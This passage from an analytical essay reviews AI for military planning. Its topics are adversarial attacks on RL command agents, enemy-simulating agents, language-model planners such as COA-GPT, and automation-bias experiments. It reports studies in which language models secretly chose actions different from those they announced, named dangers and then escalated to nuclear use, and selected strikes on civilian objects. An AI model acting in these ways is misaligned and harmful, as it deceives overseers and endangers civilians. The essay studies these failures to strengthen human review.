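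The study tested no defences. It recommends detecting altered inputs and training agents on disturbed ones, and other research suggests that such training can help. In *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025), adding noise to observations during training made agents more resistant on standard tests such as Atari games. A civilian study, *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (2026), shows why tests with clean inputs can mislead. One wind-farm controller performed very well with accurate sensors, but in four of the adversarial cases it produced hardly more power than unsteered turbines. The Atari defence might not protect a C2 agent, and the Go results are a reason to test it with attacks designed after the defence is finished.

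The C2 attack was close to a worst case, because the attacker knew the whole network and could alter every report. The attacker also chose errors that would do harm, so the attack is weak evidence of how the agents would handle ordinary mistakes, such as a scout misjudging a distance.

### Training an agent to play the enemy

An enemy that trains a program to beat a fixed opponent is a threat, but a staff can use the same method. *Using AI in Wargaming Simulation as a Multi-Domain Decision Support Tool*, by Chance, Pender and colleagues, describes Red Force Response, which the consultancy Frazer-Nash built for a project of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. The planner enters Blue's forces and plan, and an RL agent learns to defeat them.

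In the main test, Blue's armour advances on two bridges, protected by air defences, and Red has one simulated hour to stop it with strike aircraft, fighters and electronic-warfare aircraft. After 17,587 training episodes, Red won 91% of 200 test battles against a superior Blue force, compared with 27% for a plan written by a human user. Training and testing together took about 16 hours on one rented cloud machine.

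With 200 battles, random variation could move the 91% by about four points either way. A larger uncertainty is how well the figure applies to a real battle, since it is Red's win rate against this Blue force in this simulator. A real Blue commander who saw the attack coming would respond, but Chance and colleagues mention training a Blue agent only as future work.

Still, the agent's tactics are informative. Red's aircraft waited at the edge of Blue's missile range until all the aircraft meant to suppress the air defences could attack together. Red's fighters also protected a satellite ground station, because Red did better when the satellite kept reporting Blue's positions. A Blue planner might reasonably respond by attacking the station sooner or moving some air defences. But the simulator does not model fuel, so the only penalty for waiting in the air was a small one for time. Somebody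 would have to check whether real aircraft could wait that long.

The tool also uses *curiosity rewards*, which give an agent a bonus for reaching situations it cannot yet predict. A second network predicts the next state, and the bonus depends on how wrong the prediction is. If it predicts that Blue's tanks will stay put and they turn north, the error is large and the agent gets a bonus. The second network is then trained on that error, so the same situation brings a smaller bonus next time. As training continues, the bonus shrinks and the ordinary rewards for fighting and winning become the main influence on the agent.

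Chance and colleagues tested this in a separate scenario, in which Red defends a stretch of coast against a fixed Blue plan. The agent with both ordinary and curiosity rewards won 85% of 500 test battles, beating agents with only ordinary rewards or only curiosity rewards by 18% and 14% respectively. The designers had to restrict curiosity by penalizing units that left the area and cancelling the reward when, for example, a ship tried to sail onto land. Random outcomes may also distract the agent, since the result of a missile shot stays unpredictable however often the agent sees it. Curiosity doesn't always help. In the AGAMOTTO squad experiment, the agents killed nobody with or without it.

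An agent that plays the enemy requires less trust than one that commands friendly troops. If Red Force Response produces an impossible attack, a planner loses an hour finding that out, whereas people may die if a policy that commands Blue orders one. Chance and colleagues say a real Red commander might refuse the risks their agent took, but a dangerous plan is worth knowing about even if the enemy would probably reject it.

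A plan may be unsafe even when the Red agent finds no way to beat it, because the agent may have searched badly or the simulator may not include the threat. Even a successful agent usually finds only one strong way to beat the plan. *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (2026) makes a similar point about self-play, which looks for the most robust solution rather than every way to beat a given opponent. A staff that wants a list of threats would need several Red agents with different starting points, rewards or forbidden routes.

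### Evidence for a place the agent has never seen

Before relying on a policy away from its training ground, a commander should want to know how it did on maps, forces and enemy plans that the developers had locked away beforehand. Some should come from the same range as the training conditions, and others from outside it. The number of different places matters more than the number of battles. If a policy succeeds on all of n randomly chosen maps, its true failure rate could still, with 95% confidence, be as high as

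1 − 0.05^(1/n)

That is 14% for 20 maps and about 1% for 300 maps. The formula does not cover kinds of terrain missing from the sample.

Developers need to test the simulator separately. They could give it the opening positions and orders from real field exercises and compare its results with what happened, especially for movement times, detection and losses. They should also run the policy with late, missing and false reports. If the policy fails in the field, they should replace one part at a time, as the interceptor team did, to find out whether the policy or its information caused the failure.

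The Go work suggests a demanding standard for testing the agent against an enemy who studies it. A team that had no part in building the defences trains new adversaries against a frozen copy of the policy and reports how much computing was needed to beat it. Experienced officers then play Red over many battles, with a reward for winning and freedom to change their approach each time. A human staff and a simple script should each command Blue in the same battles for comparison, because a policy that loses 30% of the time may still be the best option available.

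No published C2 agent has passed a set of tests like this. Bunch and colleagues advise the Pentagon to begin with small, narrow problems, partly because broader tasks need more data and simulation. Narrow tasks are also easier to test. Developers can sample the river crossings in one region fairly thoroughly, and they could list the rivers, forces and enemy tactics on which a policy had worked.

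## Adding human guidance and language models to supply intent

A policy cannot read a written order, even if it has passed every test on one region's river crossings. If headquarters writes that it now wants the bridge left standing, someone has to express that order in numbers and retrain the policy. To shorten this process, some researchers let people guide the agent during training with examples or comments. Others give the written order to a language model, a network trained on huge amounts of text, and have it generate a plan.

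### Showing, correcting and choosing

*Scalable Interactive Machine Learning for Future Command and Control* (Madison, Novoseller and colleagues, 2024) sets out the Army Research Laboratory's agenda for the first approach. Three kinds of guidance matter most for planning, and all three produce a trained policy.

| Guidance | What a person supplies | What training does with it | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
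| Demonstration | A battle fought, or a route followed, the right way | Makes the policy act as the person did in similar situations | A small error leads to a situation that nobody demonstrated |
| Correction | A better order at the moment the agent is about to go wrong | Treats the better order as the right action in that situation | It covers only the mistakes somebody notices in time |
| Preference | A choice between two outcomes | Fits a reward function that ranks them the same way | Many different rewards fit the same choices |

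All three convey to the agent what a person wants, but not why. Suppose a squad leader demonstrates an attack that goes round the north side of a village. She may have gone north because the main street has no cover, or because families are sheltering in the south. The recorded route is the same either way, but if the enemy moves, the first reason may disappear while the second still holds. More demonstrations in different villages could help the agent distinguish the two reasons, if its observations include the families.

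Madison and colleagues list inferring human intentions for long, sophisticated planning tasks as an open problem. This is harder in a headquarters, where many people disagree. Most existing methods learn from one person or treat several people's feedback as if it came from one. If nine officers prefer a fast attack but the tenth knows it would endanger a bridge that carries the town's water, averaging their answers gives little weight to the most important one.

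### The leader's own plan as a teacher

After his AGAMOTTO agents failed to learn their mission, Corbett proposed giving them the squad leader's own plan as a demonstration to learn from. Demonstrations are usually hard to collect, but a squad leader preparing for a mission has already made a plan. Corbett assumed this plan would be far better than random movement but probably not the best possible. He suggested two established algorithms for this approach but had not tested either.

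Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) sets two networks against each other. The first, called the discriminator, receives a situation and an action and estimates the probability D that they came from the leader's plan. The second is the squad's policy, which earns a reward for passing as the leader:

r = −log(1 − D)

An action earns about 0.1 points if the discriminator assigns it a 10% probability of being the leader's, 0.7 at 50% and 2.3 at 90%. Both networks keep improving until the discriminator can no longer distinguish the agent's actions from the leader's. An extra term rewards the policy for staying varied, so it doesn't settle on one route too early.

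GAIL doesn't use the mission rewards, so the agent can't collect points by approaching the enemy without ever arriving, but it also gets no signal when it finds a better plan than the leader's.

Advantage-weighted actor-critic (AWAC) keeps the mission rewards. It also copies recorded actions, but it copies each one more or less strongly according to how well it turned out. The weight is

e^(A/λ)

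where A is the action's advantage over the critic's estimate, and λ sets how selective the copying is. With λ = 1, an action that did 2 points better than expected gets a weight of 7.4, and one that did 2 points worse gets 0.14. Training therefore copies the first about 55 times as strongly as the second. The agent starts from the leader's plan, keeps the parts that scored well, and can go on to improve on them.

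Corbett favours AWAC because it uses the mission rewards directly, but three of his variants scored well under those rewards without killing anyone. Starting from the leader's plan should bring the squad into contact with the enemy early in training, which may be enough for it to learn to win the fight. But if approaching the enemy earns more reward than fighting, a better starting point won't change that.

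GAIL also normally learns from many examples, and with a single route the discriminator could memorise its coordinates. A leader asks for a machine-made plan partly to see options she hasn't thought of, and an agent trained to resemble her own plan is less likely to produce them.

### From a written order to a plan

COA-GPT, by Goecks and Waytowich, skips training. It gives a language model (GPT-4-Turbo in the main tests) standing instructions that define its role as a military commander's assistant and include short extracts from doctrine on forms of attack and defence. The user then adds the mission, a description of the terrain with the coordinates of each bridge, and a list of every friendly and enemy unit with its position.

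Within seconds the model returns a named plan, a paragraph explaining why it is feasible, acceptable and suitable, and exactly one command for each friendly unit. A unit can move to a point and fight whatever it meets on the way, or engage a particular enemy. The user can ask for changes in ordinary English. Once the battle starts, every unit follows its command to the end unless someone issues a new plan.

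Goecks and Waytowich tested this in the StarCraft II version of TigerClaw. They generated five plans with each version of the system and simulated each plan ten times. The text-only version, with no human feedback, had a higher average score than any of the RL agents from the laboratory's 2022 experiment. Adding a map image lowered the score to about the RL agents' level. After feedback, the best version came within 3.4% of the human expert's score.

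This is an impressive result for a model that had never practised the battle, when the best RL agents had needed 112,000 practice battles. But COA-GPT lost more of its own units than the RL agents or the human did. Goecks and Waytowich suggest that this was because it gave one order at the start, while the others could react throughout. The enemy was also easy to plan against, since Red held fixed positions and its aircraft flew a fixed patrol.

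Every plan received the same two comments as feedback. The first was to attack the enemy's aircraft with both aviation units. The second was to send only the scout to the northern bridge, and the remaining ground units in two groups towards the enemy's artillery. These are good tactical instructions from somebody who knew the battle, so the improvement shows that the model can carry out sound advice, but it is weak evidence that the model understood what the commander was trying to achieve.

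The mission text orders the force to cross, destroy the enemy and "ultimately seize" Objective Lion, and the last of these goals was missing from the RL agents' reward. Goecks and Waytowich still scored the plans with the old rules for crossings, kills and losses, and they do not report how often Blue took Lion. The text also doesn't explain that taking Lion would let the division pass through to the east. COA-GPT therefore received a fuller statement of the task than any RL agent had, but not its purpose, and the test could not have detected whether its plans served either. *WARBENCH* (2026), a benchmark for language models in military decisions, notes that most evaluations still rely on tactical measures of this kind, and warns that optimizing for casualties or ground gained may repeat the old errors of attrition warfare.

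### Plans that have to survive a simulated enemy

A plan that reads well may still send bombers past an air-defence battery. In *IFPV* (2026), Huang, Hu and colleagues, most of them at Zhengzhou University in China, divide planning among several language-model roles and test the result in a simulator. The input is the commander's intent in words, plus the positions, ammunition and weapons of both sides. One role proposes routes, another estimates the likely success and losses on each, and a third assigns timed actions to bombers and escorting fighters. A rule-based program rejects plans that break physical limits and sends them back for repair.

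The surviving plan then faces a simulated opponent, a smaller language model retrained on recorded flights to predict where the attacking aircraft will go next. Its training gives extra weight to the bombers because a version trained without this seemed to be misled by decoys.

Huang and colleagues report that the system succeeded in 86% of missions, compared with 72% for a single language model planning in one step, a relative improvement of 19.4%. They measured this against an opponent labelled "No_Brain", which generally stopped fewer plans than the opponent that predicts flight paths. Against the predicting opponent, the full system succeeded in 61% of missions, while plans written directly by Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, succeeded in 49%.

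The study also compared ways of judging plans by having a language model, human experts and the simulator each rank seven of them. The experts differed from the simulator only over which of the best two came first, while the language model put four of the seven in the wrong place. The plan it ranked fourth looked reasonable on paper but suffered severe losses against an opponent that predicted its movements. This is a good argument for testing plans instead of asking a language model whether they are sound, but a weaker one for making the simulator the final judge. The plan the simulator ranked last, Plan 7, has the same number as the plan with the highest success rate (73%) in another of the study's tests against the same opponent. If the numbering is consistent, one of those results needs explaining.

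The checking stage does not test plans against the commander's intent. The simulator counts a mission as successful if it destroys the enemy's command centre within 20 simulated seconds, and the final score subtracts weighted amounts for losses, ammunition and departures from the planned route. People chose those weights, just as they chose the 10 points for crossing the wadi. A plan that destroyed the command centre in time would pass even if it also closed an ally's airfields.

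*Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) pays more attention to purpose. Park, Shim and Kim, who work at South Korea's defence ministry, its defence research agency and Inha University, base the design on the staff's planning process, step by step. A language model reads the higher headquarters' order and extracts the assigned task, the purpose and any unstated tasks. In their example, the task is to secure an objective and the purpose is to let follow-on forces manoeuvre, which is almost exactly what TigerClaw's reward function left out. Other models combine maps, weather and sensor reports into a picture of the enemy. Software then generates several plans, plays them against the enemy's most likely plan, and recommends one with an explanation.

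Park, Shim and Kim partly recognise two weak points in their design. An error in reading the order carries through every later stage, so they call for the greatest precision in that step. And where scouts have not found an enemy unit, a generative model places it on the map according to enemy doctrine, with a dashed outline. This helps only if the enemy follows its doctrine. They ran no experiments, and they deliberately leave out strategy because it involves diplomacy and politics. The system would therefore take the operation's purpose from the higher-level order and could not assess whether that purpose still makes sense.

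They also write that current AI can generate "all possible" courses of action once the data are available, but a Swedish study shows why this is unrealistic.

### Four and a half thousand placements in eight minutes

In *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations*, Schubert, Hansen and colleagues (2025) used a Swedish Defence Research Agency method to study where a mechanized battalion should place its platoons to stop an enemy advancing across Rådmansö, a coastal area near Norrtälje. The method uses neither RL nor a language model. The researchers marked 14 possible battle areas on the map, which allows 14¹⁶ placements of 16 platoons, or about two billion billion.

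The program begins with 256 platoon placements spread evenly over the possibilities and simulates the fighting in each, using loss tables from a U.S. Army school. It then makes new placements by moving one platoon or by mixing two good placements, tests them, and discards the worst. For ten platoons, it examines about 4,500 of the 289 billion possible placements and takes 456 seconds on average on twelve processor cores.

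It prefers the placement with the lowest value of

X = R + 0.2 × (Blue losses) − 0.1 × (Red losses)

where R is the strength of the Red force that breaks through. The formula is as artificial as any reward function, but an officer can read it. Since every Red platoon that gets through is also one that Blue failed to destroy, letting one through costs 1.1 times its strength, while each Blue platoon saved is worth 0.2 times its own. The program will therefore let a Red platoon pass if doing so saves more than five and a half Blue platoons of equal strength. A commander who must hold the line at any cost can reject that exchange, have someone change one number, and get new plans in eight minutes. An RL agent would need retraining.

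The program groups similar placements and shows the best of each group, which is easier for a person to check than a ranked list of near-copies. With seven platoons, the smallest force that could stop Red, it found 51 groups, and only two contained a winning placement, so an officer can see at once that there is little room for error.

This speed depends on a very simple simulated battle, which ignores terrain and weather and has Red drive along fixed routes whatever Blue does. Schubert and colleagues' method therefore has the same trouble with an adaptive enemy as an RL agent trained against a script. Its formula also has no term for the town or the ally. The method does express the commander's priorities as three weights that people can inspect. A language model could plausibly draft those weights from a written order, leaving an officer to check three numbers instead of a whole plan, though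 none of these studies tried it.

### Fluent reasoning and sound judgement

A staff officer can use the prompt to give a language model facts that no amount of RL training would supply, such as that an ally will close its airfields if the bridge falls. The model may even raise that possibility without being told, because its training data includes a great deal about alliances. It is harder to establish whether the model gives such a fact the right weight when it chooses what to do.

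*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence. Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two nuclear-armed rivals in 21 games. The two sides moved at the same time. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention, and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

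Much of the models' reasoning was good. It covered credibility, reputation and the danger of a spiral in which each side mistakes the other's defence for attack. The models usually predicted their opponents fairly well, and they sometimes built trust at low stakes to exploit it later.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. All-out nuclear war happened three times. A model chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a slightly lower level of escalation, which a rule that simulated accidents raised to all-out war.

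On several turns, the models combined good analysis with bad judgement. Claude wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation" and threatened a strategic nuclear strike on the same turn. Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's empty threats might be hiding a real attack, but still predicted restraint and lost. A supervisor reading either explanation would have been wrongly reassured, because the model had named the relevant danger but did not act on it.

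Time pressure changed behaviour most. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was so restrained that it lost every game against the other models. With a deadline, it won six of eight, and the highest level of escalation it typically reached rose from nuclear posturing to beyond the threat of a strategic strike. Payne concludes that a model that looks safe under one time limit may be dangerous under another. This is probably the study's most useful finding for military planning tools, because armies want them for decisions that must be made quickly.

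The frequency of nuclear use is harder to apply to real crises. Every game ended with a winner, which makes concessions unattractive. The instructions gave the leaders personalities, some of them reckless, and told some players that their opportunity might not return. The deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time from the effect of the story. No people played the same games for comparison, and newer models have since replaced all three. Payne cites an earlier experiment by Lamparth and colleagues (2024) that compared language models with national-security experts in a U.S.–China crisis. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was worded.

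Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe two staff-college exercises involving the U.S. Army War College in July 2025, in which people used Donovan, a planning assistant from the company Scale AI. In a Pacific wargame, where Donovan ran on GPT-4o, a team asked it for a plan as soon as the rules allowed. The plan looked valid but ignored limits on resources. The team noticed only after thirty minutes of play, and even then one member answered that "the machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

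In the other exercise, student strategists wrote American policy options after a Chinese cyberattack. Their final proposal was much less aggressive than Donovan's first recommendation, which fits Payne's results. But Donovan's output never included Taiwan, which the students had not mentioned. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that such models cannot reason about possibilities that nothing in their input suggests, and that no amount of prompting would help.

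That conclusion goes too far. The students missed Taiwan as well, and it took an experienced facilitator to notice, so the episode separates an expert from novices at least as clearly as people from machines. A language model has certainly read about Taiwan. Asking it which other governments might react could well have produced the answer, and nobody reports trying. Wilcox and Metcalf call their own evidence anecdotal, and GPT-4o was already an older model when they published. (The Army's Command and General Staff College has experimented with AI-enabled wargaming too, according to an article that Corbett cites.)

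The models in Payne's tournament raised the right considerations and then acted against them, whereas Donovan, in the War College exercises, left out considerations that mattered. Better models and prompts should reduce such omissions. The fault in Payne's models is more worrying for strategic mapping, because a staff cannot correct it by adding information that the model already has.

It would be easy to test directly whether intent changes a plan. Researchers could give a planner the same battle with two different purposes, such as keeping a bridge for the division's advance and denying it to the enemy. Officers who had not seen the orders would then say which purpose each plan served. If they could not tell, the intent had changed only the plan's wording.

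### What armies are using in 2026

Language models have moved into military planning faster than RL agents have. Public information is incomplete, and Park, Shim and Kim warn that secrecy makes it hard to judge how mature these systems are.

| System | Job | Known method | Stage | Public evidence of RL in its planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Smart System | Analysing intelligence, prioritising targets | Includes a language model | In operational use | None |
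| Thunderforge | Planning for a whole theater of war | Language models | Pentagon project | None |
| Donovan | Helping staffs to plan | Language model | Used in War College exercises | None |
| DASH and MASH tools | Air battle management | Mostly undisclosed | Air Force experiments | None |
| COA-GPT | Drafting courses of action | Language model | Army research | None |
| Smack's planning models | Air campaigns and strikes | Deep RL, according to the company | Work with the Air Force | The company's own statements |
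| AGAMOTTO | Squad attack plans | RL | Laboratory prototype | Yes |

The entry for Maven is based on a March 2026 *Washington Post* report, which Park, Shim and Kim cite. According to the report, Anthropic's model Claude helped analyse intelligence and prioritise targets during the campaign against Iran. The headline also mentioned "a bitter feud", so Claude's place in the system may have changed since. Prioritising targets is a narrower job than choosing a course of action. Corbett describes Thunderforge as supporting strategic and theater-level planning with language models, together with battle-management software such as Lattice, from the defence company Anduril.

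Smack is the most likely exception to the pattern, but the company has published no test showing what its RL contributes. AGAMOTTO is the clearest documented case of RL in this list, but it is also the least ready for use.

RL enters the other systems indirectly, because developers commonly use it to finish training the language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training favours the kinds they rated highly. Payne suspects that this explains GPT-5.2's restraint in games without a deadline, though he cannot prove it from outside OpenAI. If he is right, a headquarters that adopts such a model also adopts a reward function that its commander has never seen, shaped by raters who judged whether answers were helpful and harmless.

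## Human oversight of machine-made recommendations

A headquarters can reject a planning tool's recommendation even when it cannot inspect the values trained into the tool. Armies rely heavily on this safeguard. In June 2026 a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions", in a report carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The protection this gives depends on what that person knows and how long they have to decide.

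### Approving, watching and setting limits

People can oversee a machine in roughly three ways. They can approve each action before the machine takes it (a human "in the loop"). They can watch the machine act and stop it if necessary (a human "on the loop"). Or they can set goals and limits beforehand, such as an area, a time window and a list of permitted targets, and let the machine act within them.

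| Arrangement | What the person must know | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| Approves each action | Why the action serves the mission, and what the alternatives were | As long as the action can wait |
| Watches and can stop | What normal behaviour looks like, and the early signs of trouble | From the first visible sign until the harm is irreversible |
| Sets goals and limits beforehand | What situations the machine may meet, and how it behaves in them | Hours or months in advance, but none during the action |

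Approving every order is rarely practical. If an agent gives 600 orders in a battle and an officer spends a minute on each, the approvals take ten hours, but a TigerClaw battle lasts about eight hours. In practice, people approve whole plans, so one approval covers hundreds of actions that nobody reviewed individually.

Watching works only if

time to notice + time to judge + time for the stop order to take effect < time until the harm is irreversible

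Suppose an agent sends tanks towards a bridge four minutes away that they must not cross. The officer watching notices after 90 seconds, takes 60 seconds to rule out a good reason for the move, and needs 30 seconds to halt the tanks. She stops them with a minute to spare. If the agent had ordered artillery fire that lands in 40 seconds, the same three-minute response would have come far too late, so she can control the tanks but not the artillery.

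A person who sets limits in advance knows the least about the situation in which the machine will act. Commanders accept this when they write mission orders, but their subordinates, unlike an RL policy, understand the purpose of the operation. One big advantage of limits is that ordinary software can enforce a no-fire area whatever the policy has learned, so nobody has to trust the policy to respect it.

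American doctrine is moving along this range toward greater autonomy. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. According to NDTV, the new text describes current practice as a human initiating actions, but anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems. The official's assurance was about today's systems, so it does not strictly contradict the doctrine, but it gives little reason for confidence about the next generation.

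### How approval becomes empty

An RL policy's output doesn't include reasons. Suppose that at the wadi the policy assigns 62% to the northern crossing, 31% to the southern one and 7% to waiting, and that its critic values Blue's position at 48 points. The 62% is how often the policy would choose the northern crossing, though an officer might mistake it for the chance of success. The 48 points are an expected score, in units a programmer chose. The officer can run the plan in the simulator to see what happens, and move Red's artillery to see whether the plan changes. These checks are useful, but they take time and don't show whether the plan depends on an error in the simulator.

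Language models do supply reasons, but the models in Payne's nuclear games sometimes named the main danger and then acted against their own analysis.

Software may also remove options before the commander sees them. War on the Rocks calls this the "triage trap" and distinguishes it from automation bias, in which a commander sees several options but gives the recommended one too much weight. For example, a tool might discard every plan with predicted losses above a limit the contractor chose, including one that would have saved a vital bridge with losses the commander would willingly have accepted. She would then sign an order without having made that choice herself. The essay attributes the problem more to institutions that value speed and apparent certainty over deliberation than to the software.

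Automation bias takes two forms. People act on wrong advice (an error of commission), or they fail to act because the machine raised no alarm (an error of omission). Accurate tools can make these errors more common. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review by Lyell and Coiera in which people made more such errors with constantly accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. A plausible reason is that checking an accurate tool rarely turns up a mistake. If a tool is wrong once in 50 plans and an officer reviews five a day, she meets a bad plan about every ten days, and the rest of the time she spends minutes checking and finds nothing.

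*Algorithm aversion*, the opposite of automation bias, means rejecting a machine's advice when it deserves to be followed. An army that worries only about automation bias may buy a system whose good advice nobody uses.

### What experiments have found

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on automation bias in a national-security setting. They recruited 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had to use the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to judge whether it was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds with feedback, they played ten rounds in which the aircraft was partly hidden and they had 7 or 10 seconds to look at it.

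In each round, participants first gave an answer. In most rounds, they then received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing, and randomised whether the advice was right.

People with the least background in AI had about a 20% chance of changing their answer when the advice came from an AI. The chance rose to 25% for people with a moderate background and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which a little knowledge makes people overconfident. People also changed their answers more often in the harder rounds, and less often if they had done well during practice.

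The curve is suggestive, but it measures how much participants relied on the machine, not how often they made mistakes. Much of the advice was correct, and participants who switched to a correct answer used the tool well. They were also members of the public with nothing at stake.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier sample. In the easier rounds, where a careful look could reveal the answer, the cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials, including those where the advice was right, and the public did so in 9.0%. When the advice was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public. The cadets were better at the task to begin with, but the difference remained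 after adjusting for practice scores. Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain it but say they cannot prove that.

They also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that aversion is by far the more common problem. The 45% figure is doubtful. They say they looked for advice that contradicted a person's first answer, but they count 1,592 such trials for the public. With 702 people playing five easier rounds each, and AI advice in four of nine conditions, those rounds would produce about 1,560 trials with AI advice. The count therefore seems to include nearly every trial with AI advice, even those where the AI agreed with the person's first answer. If so, a cadet who answered correctly and kept her answer after the AI agreed was counted as averse to algorithms. The real rate of aversion could be far lower, and could differ between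 the two groups.

In a larger study, "Black Box Warfare", researchers built a close replica of a real targeting tool and tested it in two experiments on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from the software than when it came from human intelligence officers, especially when many civilians were at risk. More detailed information closed this gap. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias. Schneier (2026) reproduces the study's abstract in *AI for Military Support*, and one of the researchers describes the results in Shereshevsky (2026), *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*.

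Reports from Gaza suggest the opposite. A passage from the study, quoted in a reader's comment on Schneier's post, mentions claims that Israeli operators approved suggestions from a system called Lavender in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think the early reporting on this was probably wrong, and that the error rate reflected the confidence level commanders had chosen to accept. If they are right, better reviewers would have made little difference, because commanders had already made the decision that mattered. In any case, people who know that researchers are observing them may take more care than an operator at the end of a long shift.

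*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports a survey experiment with more senior officers, who were students at the U.S. Army and Naval War Colleges. They trusted AI more for strategic deliberation when its purpose was non-lethal, when it was precise, when people kept some control and when international bodies supervised it. The experiment measured trust and did not test whether officers catch the AI's mistakes.

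My reading of these studies together would be too generous if it stopped at "soldiers don't blindly trust machines".­

Every test that involved a decision used a quick one, either identifying an aircraft or approving a strike. A course of action contains dozens of assumptions about fuel, timing, weather and the enemy, and a reviewer can miss one even without trusting the machine too much. In the aircraft experiments, people also had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas a staff officer with a planning tool often sees the machine's plan first. The War College team that lost half an hour to an unworkable plan worked under conditions closer to real planning, but it was only one team.

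### Making review do some work

Several changes could turn approval into a real check, but researchers have tested few of them on military users.

| Measure | What the reviewer gains | Evidence from these experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Showing the information behind a recommendation | Something to check against other sources | Tested on Israeli personnel; it closed the gap in approval between software and human sources |
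| Stating how reliable the tool is | A reason to check more or less closely | Tested on cadets and the public, with labels only |
| Showing rejected options and assumptions | A chance to reverse a bad filter | Not tested |
| Practice with deliberately wrong advice | Experience of how the tool fails | Not tested as training |
| Measuring how often reviewers catch errors | A figure for the quality of the review | Done for aircraft identification, not for courses of action |

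The Israeli result is encouraging, but higher approval does not necessarily mean better decisions. If an explanation leads people to accept sound and unsound strikes equally often, it has only made the tool more persuasive. A stronger test would plant errors in some recommendations and check whether the explanation helps people find them.

Statements about reliability carry a similar risk. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when the adviser was described as "extensively tested" and in 4.6% when it was described as still in testing, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. The accuracy of the advice was randomised separately from the label, so the label carried no information about whether the advice was right. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as good calibration. It was sensible given what the cadets had been told, but an army that overstates its testing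 would mislead them.

A useful statement of uncertainty would be specific to the plan, such as "This plan succeeded in 83 of 100 simulated battles, and in 31 of 100 when Red had a second artillery battery." An officer who read this would know to ask her scouts to look for a second battery. The statement covers only uncertainty inside the simulator, so it should come with a list of what the simulator leaves out.

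Software could also adjust its own authority as conditions change. Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, propose a rule for this:

rate of change of authority = k₁T + k₂S − k₃σ

T is the person's trust in the machine, S is how far the two share a picture of the situation, σ is the uncertainty of the environment, and the k's are their weights. With the example's starting values, the rate is 0.45 × 0.40 + 0.35 × 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.35 = 0.18, so the machine gains authority. In a simulated hour of planning a strike near civilians, the machine's authority rose gradually for 30 minutes. Trust then collapsed faster than the oversight could scale the machine back, and the machine abruptly lost its authority. No people took part, so this is an illustration, not evidence about real teams. It does raise the worry that a machine may hand a problem back at the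 hardest moment to someone who has stopped following it.

A test of how well officers review machine-made plans should measure both the share of flawed plans they reject and the share of sound plans they reject. Suppose trainers slip 20 flawed plans among 80 sound ones, and an officer rejects 14 of the flawed plans and 8 of the sound ones. That officer has a catch rate of 70% and a false-rejection rate of 10%. An officer who rejected 70% of all plans at random would have about the same catch rate, but would also reject about 70% of the sound plans. The test needs a reasonably large number of flawed plans, because 14 catches out of 20 are compatible with a true catch rate anywhere from about 48% to 85%.

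The trainers should plant errors the tool actually makes, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather, along with some that no tool has made yet. Otherwise officers will learn to spot only faults that are already known. Such exercises would cost little compared with the tools themselves but, somewhat surprisingly, they aren't yet routine.

### Who answers for the plan

The law of armed conflict places its duties on people. Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions binds those who "plan or decide upon" an attack. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and choose methods that minimize civilian harm. They must not launch an attack if they expect civilian harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage. Where several targets offer a similar advantage, they must pick the one that endangers civilians least. The United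 States has not ratified the protocol, though it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

A planning tool makes it harder to say what each of these duties requires. A commander cannot choose the least dangerous target if a filter removed it from her screen. A high score does not verify a target unless somebody knows what data produced it. What is "feasible" depends partly on the time available. When software saves a crew 18 minutes of planning, the crew can hardly argue that a two-minute check was impossible, unless the target was about to disappear.

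A commander also cannot assume that the tool has screened out unlawful options. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 crisis simulations with three general-purpose language models, and all three selected strikes on civilian objects. LLaMA-3.1 averaged 3.47 such strikes per simulation and Gemini-2.5 averaged 0.90, so the legal risk depended partly on which model was used. The models' tolerance for civilian harm rose as the crises went on, from 16.5 to 27.7 on Drinkall's index of simulated casualties. An officer who checked only the first few recommendations would have stopped checking as the advice got worse. These were unmodified public models that have since been superseded, and military versions may behave differently.

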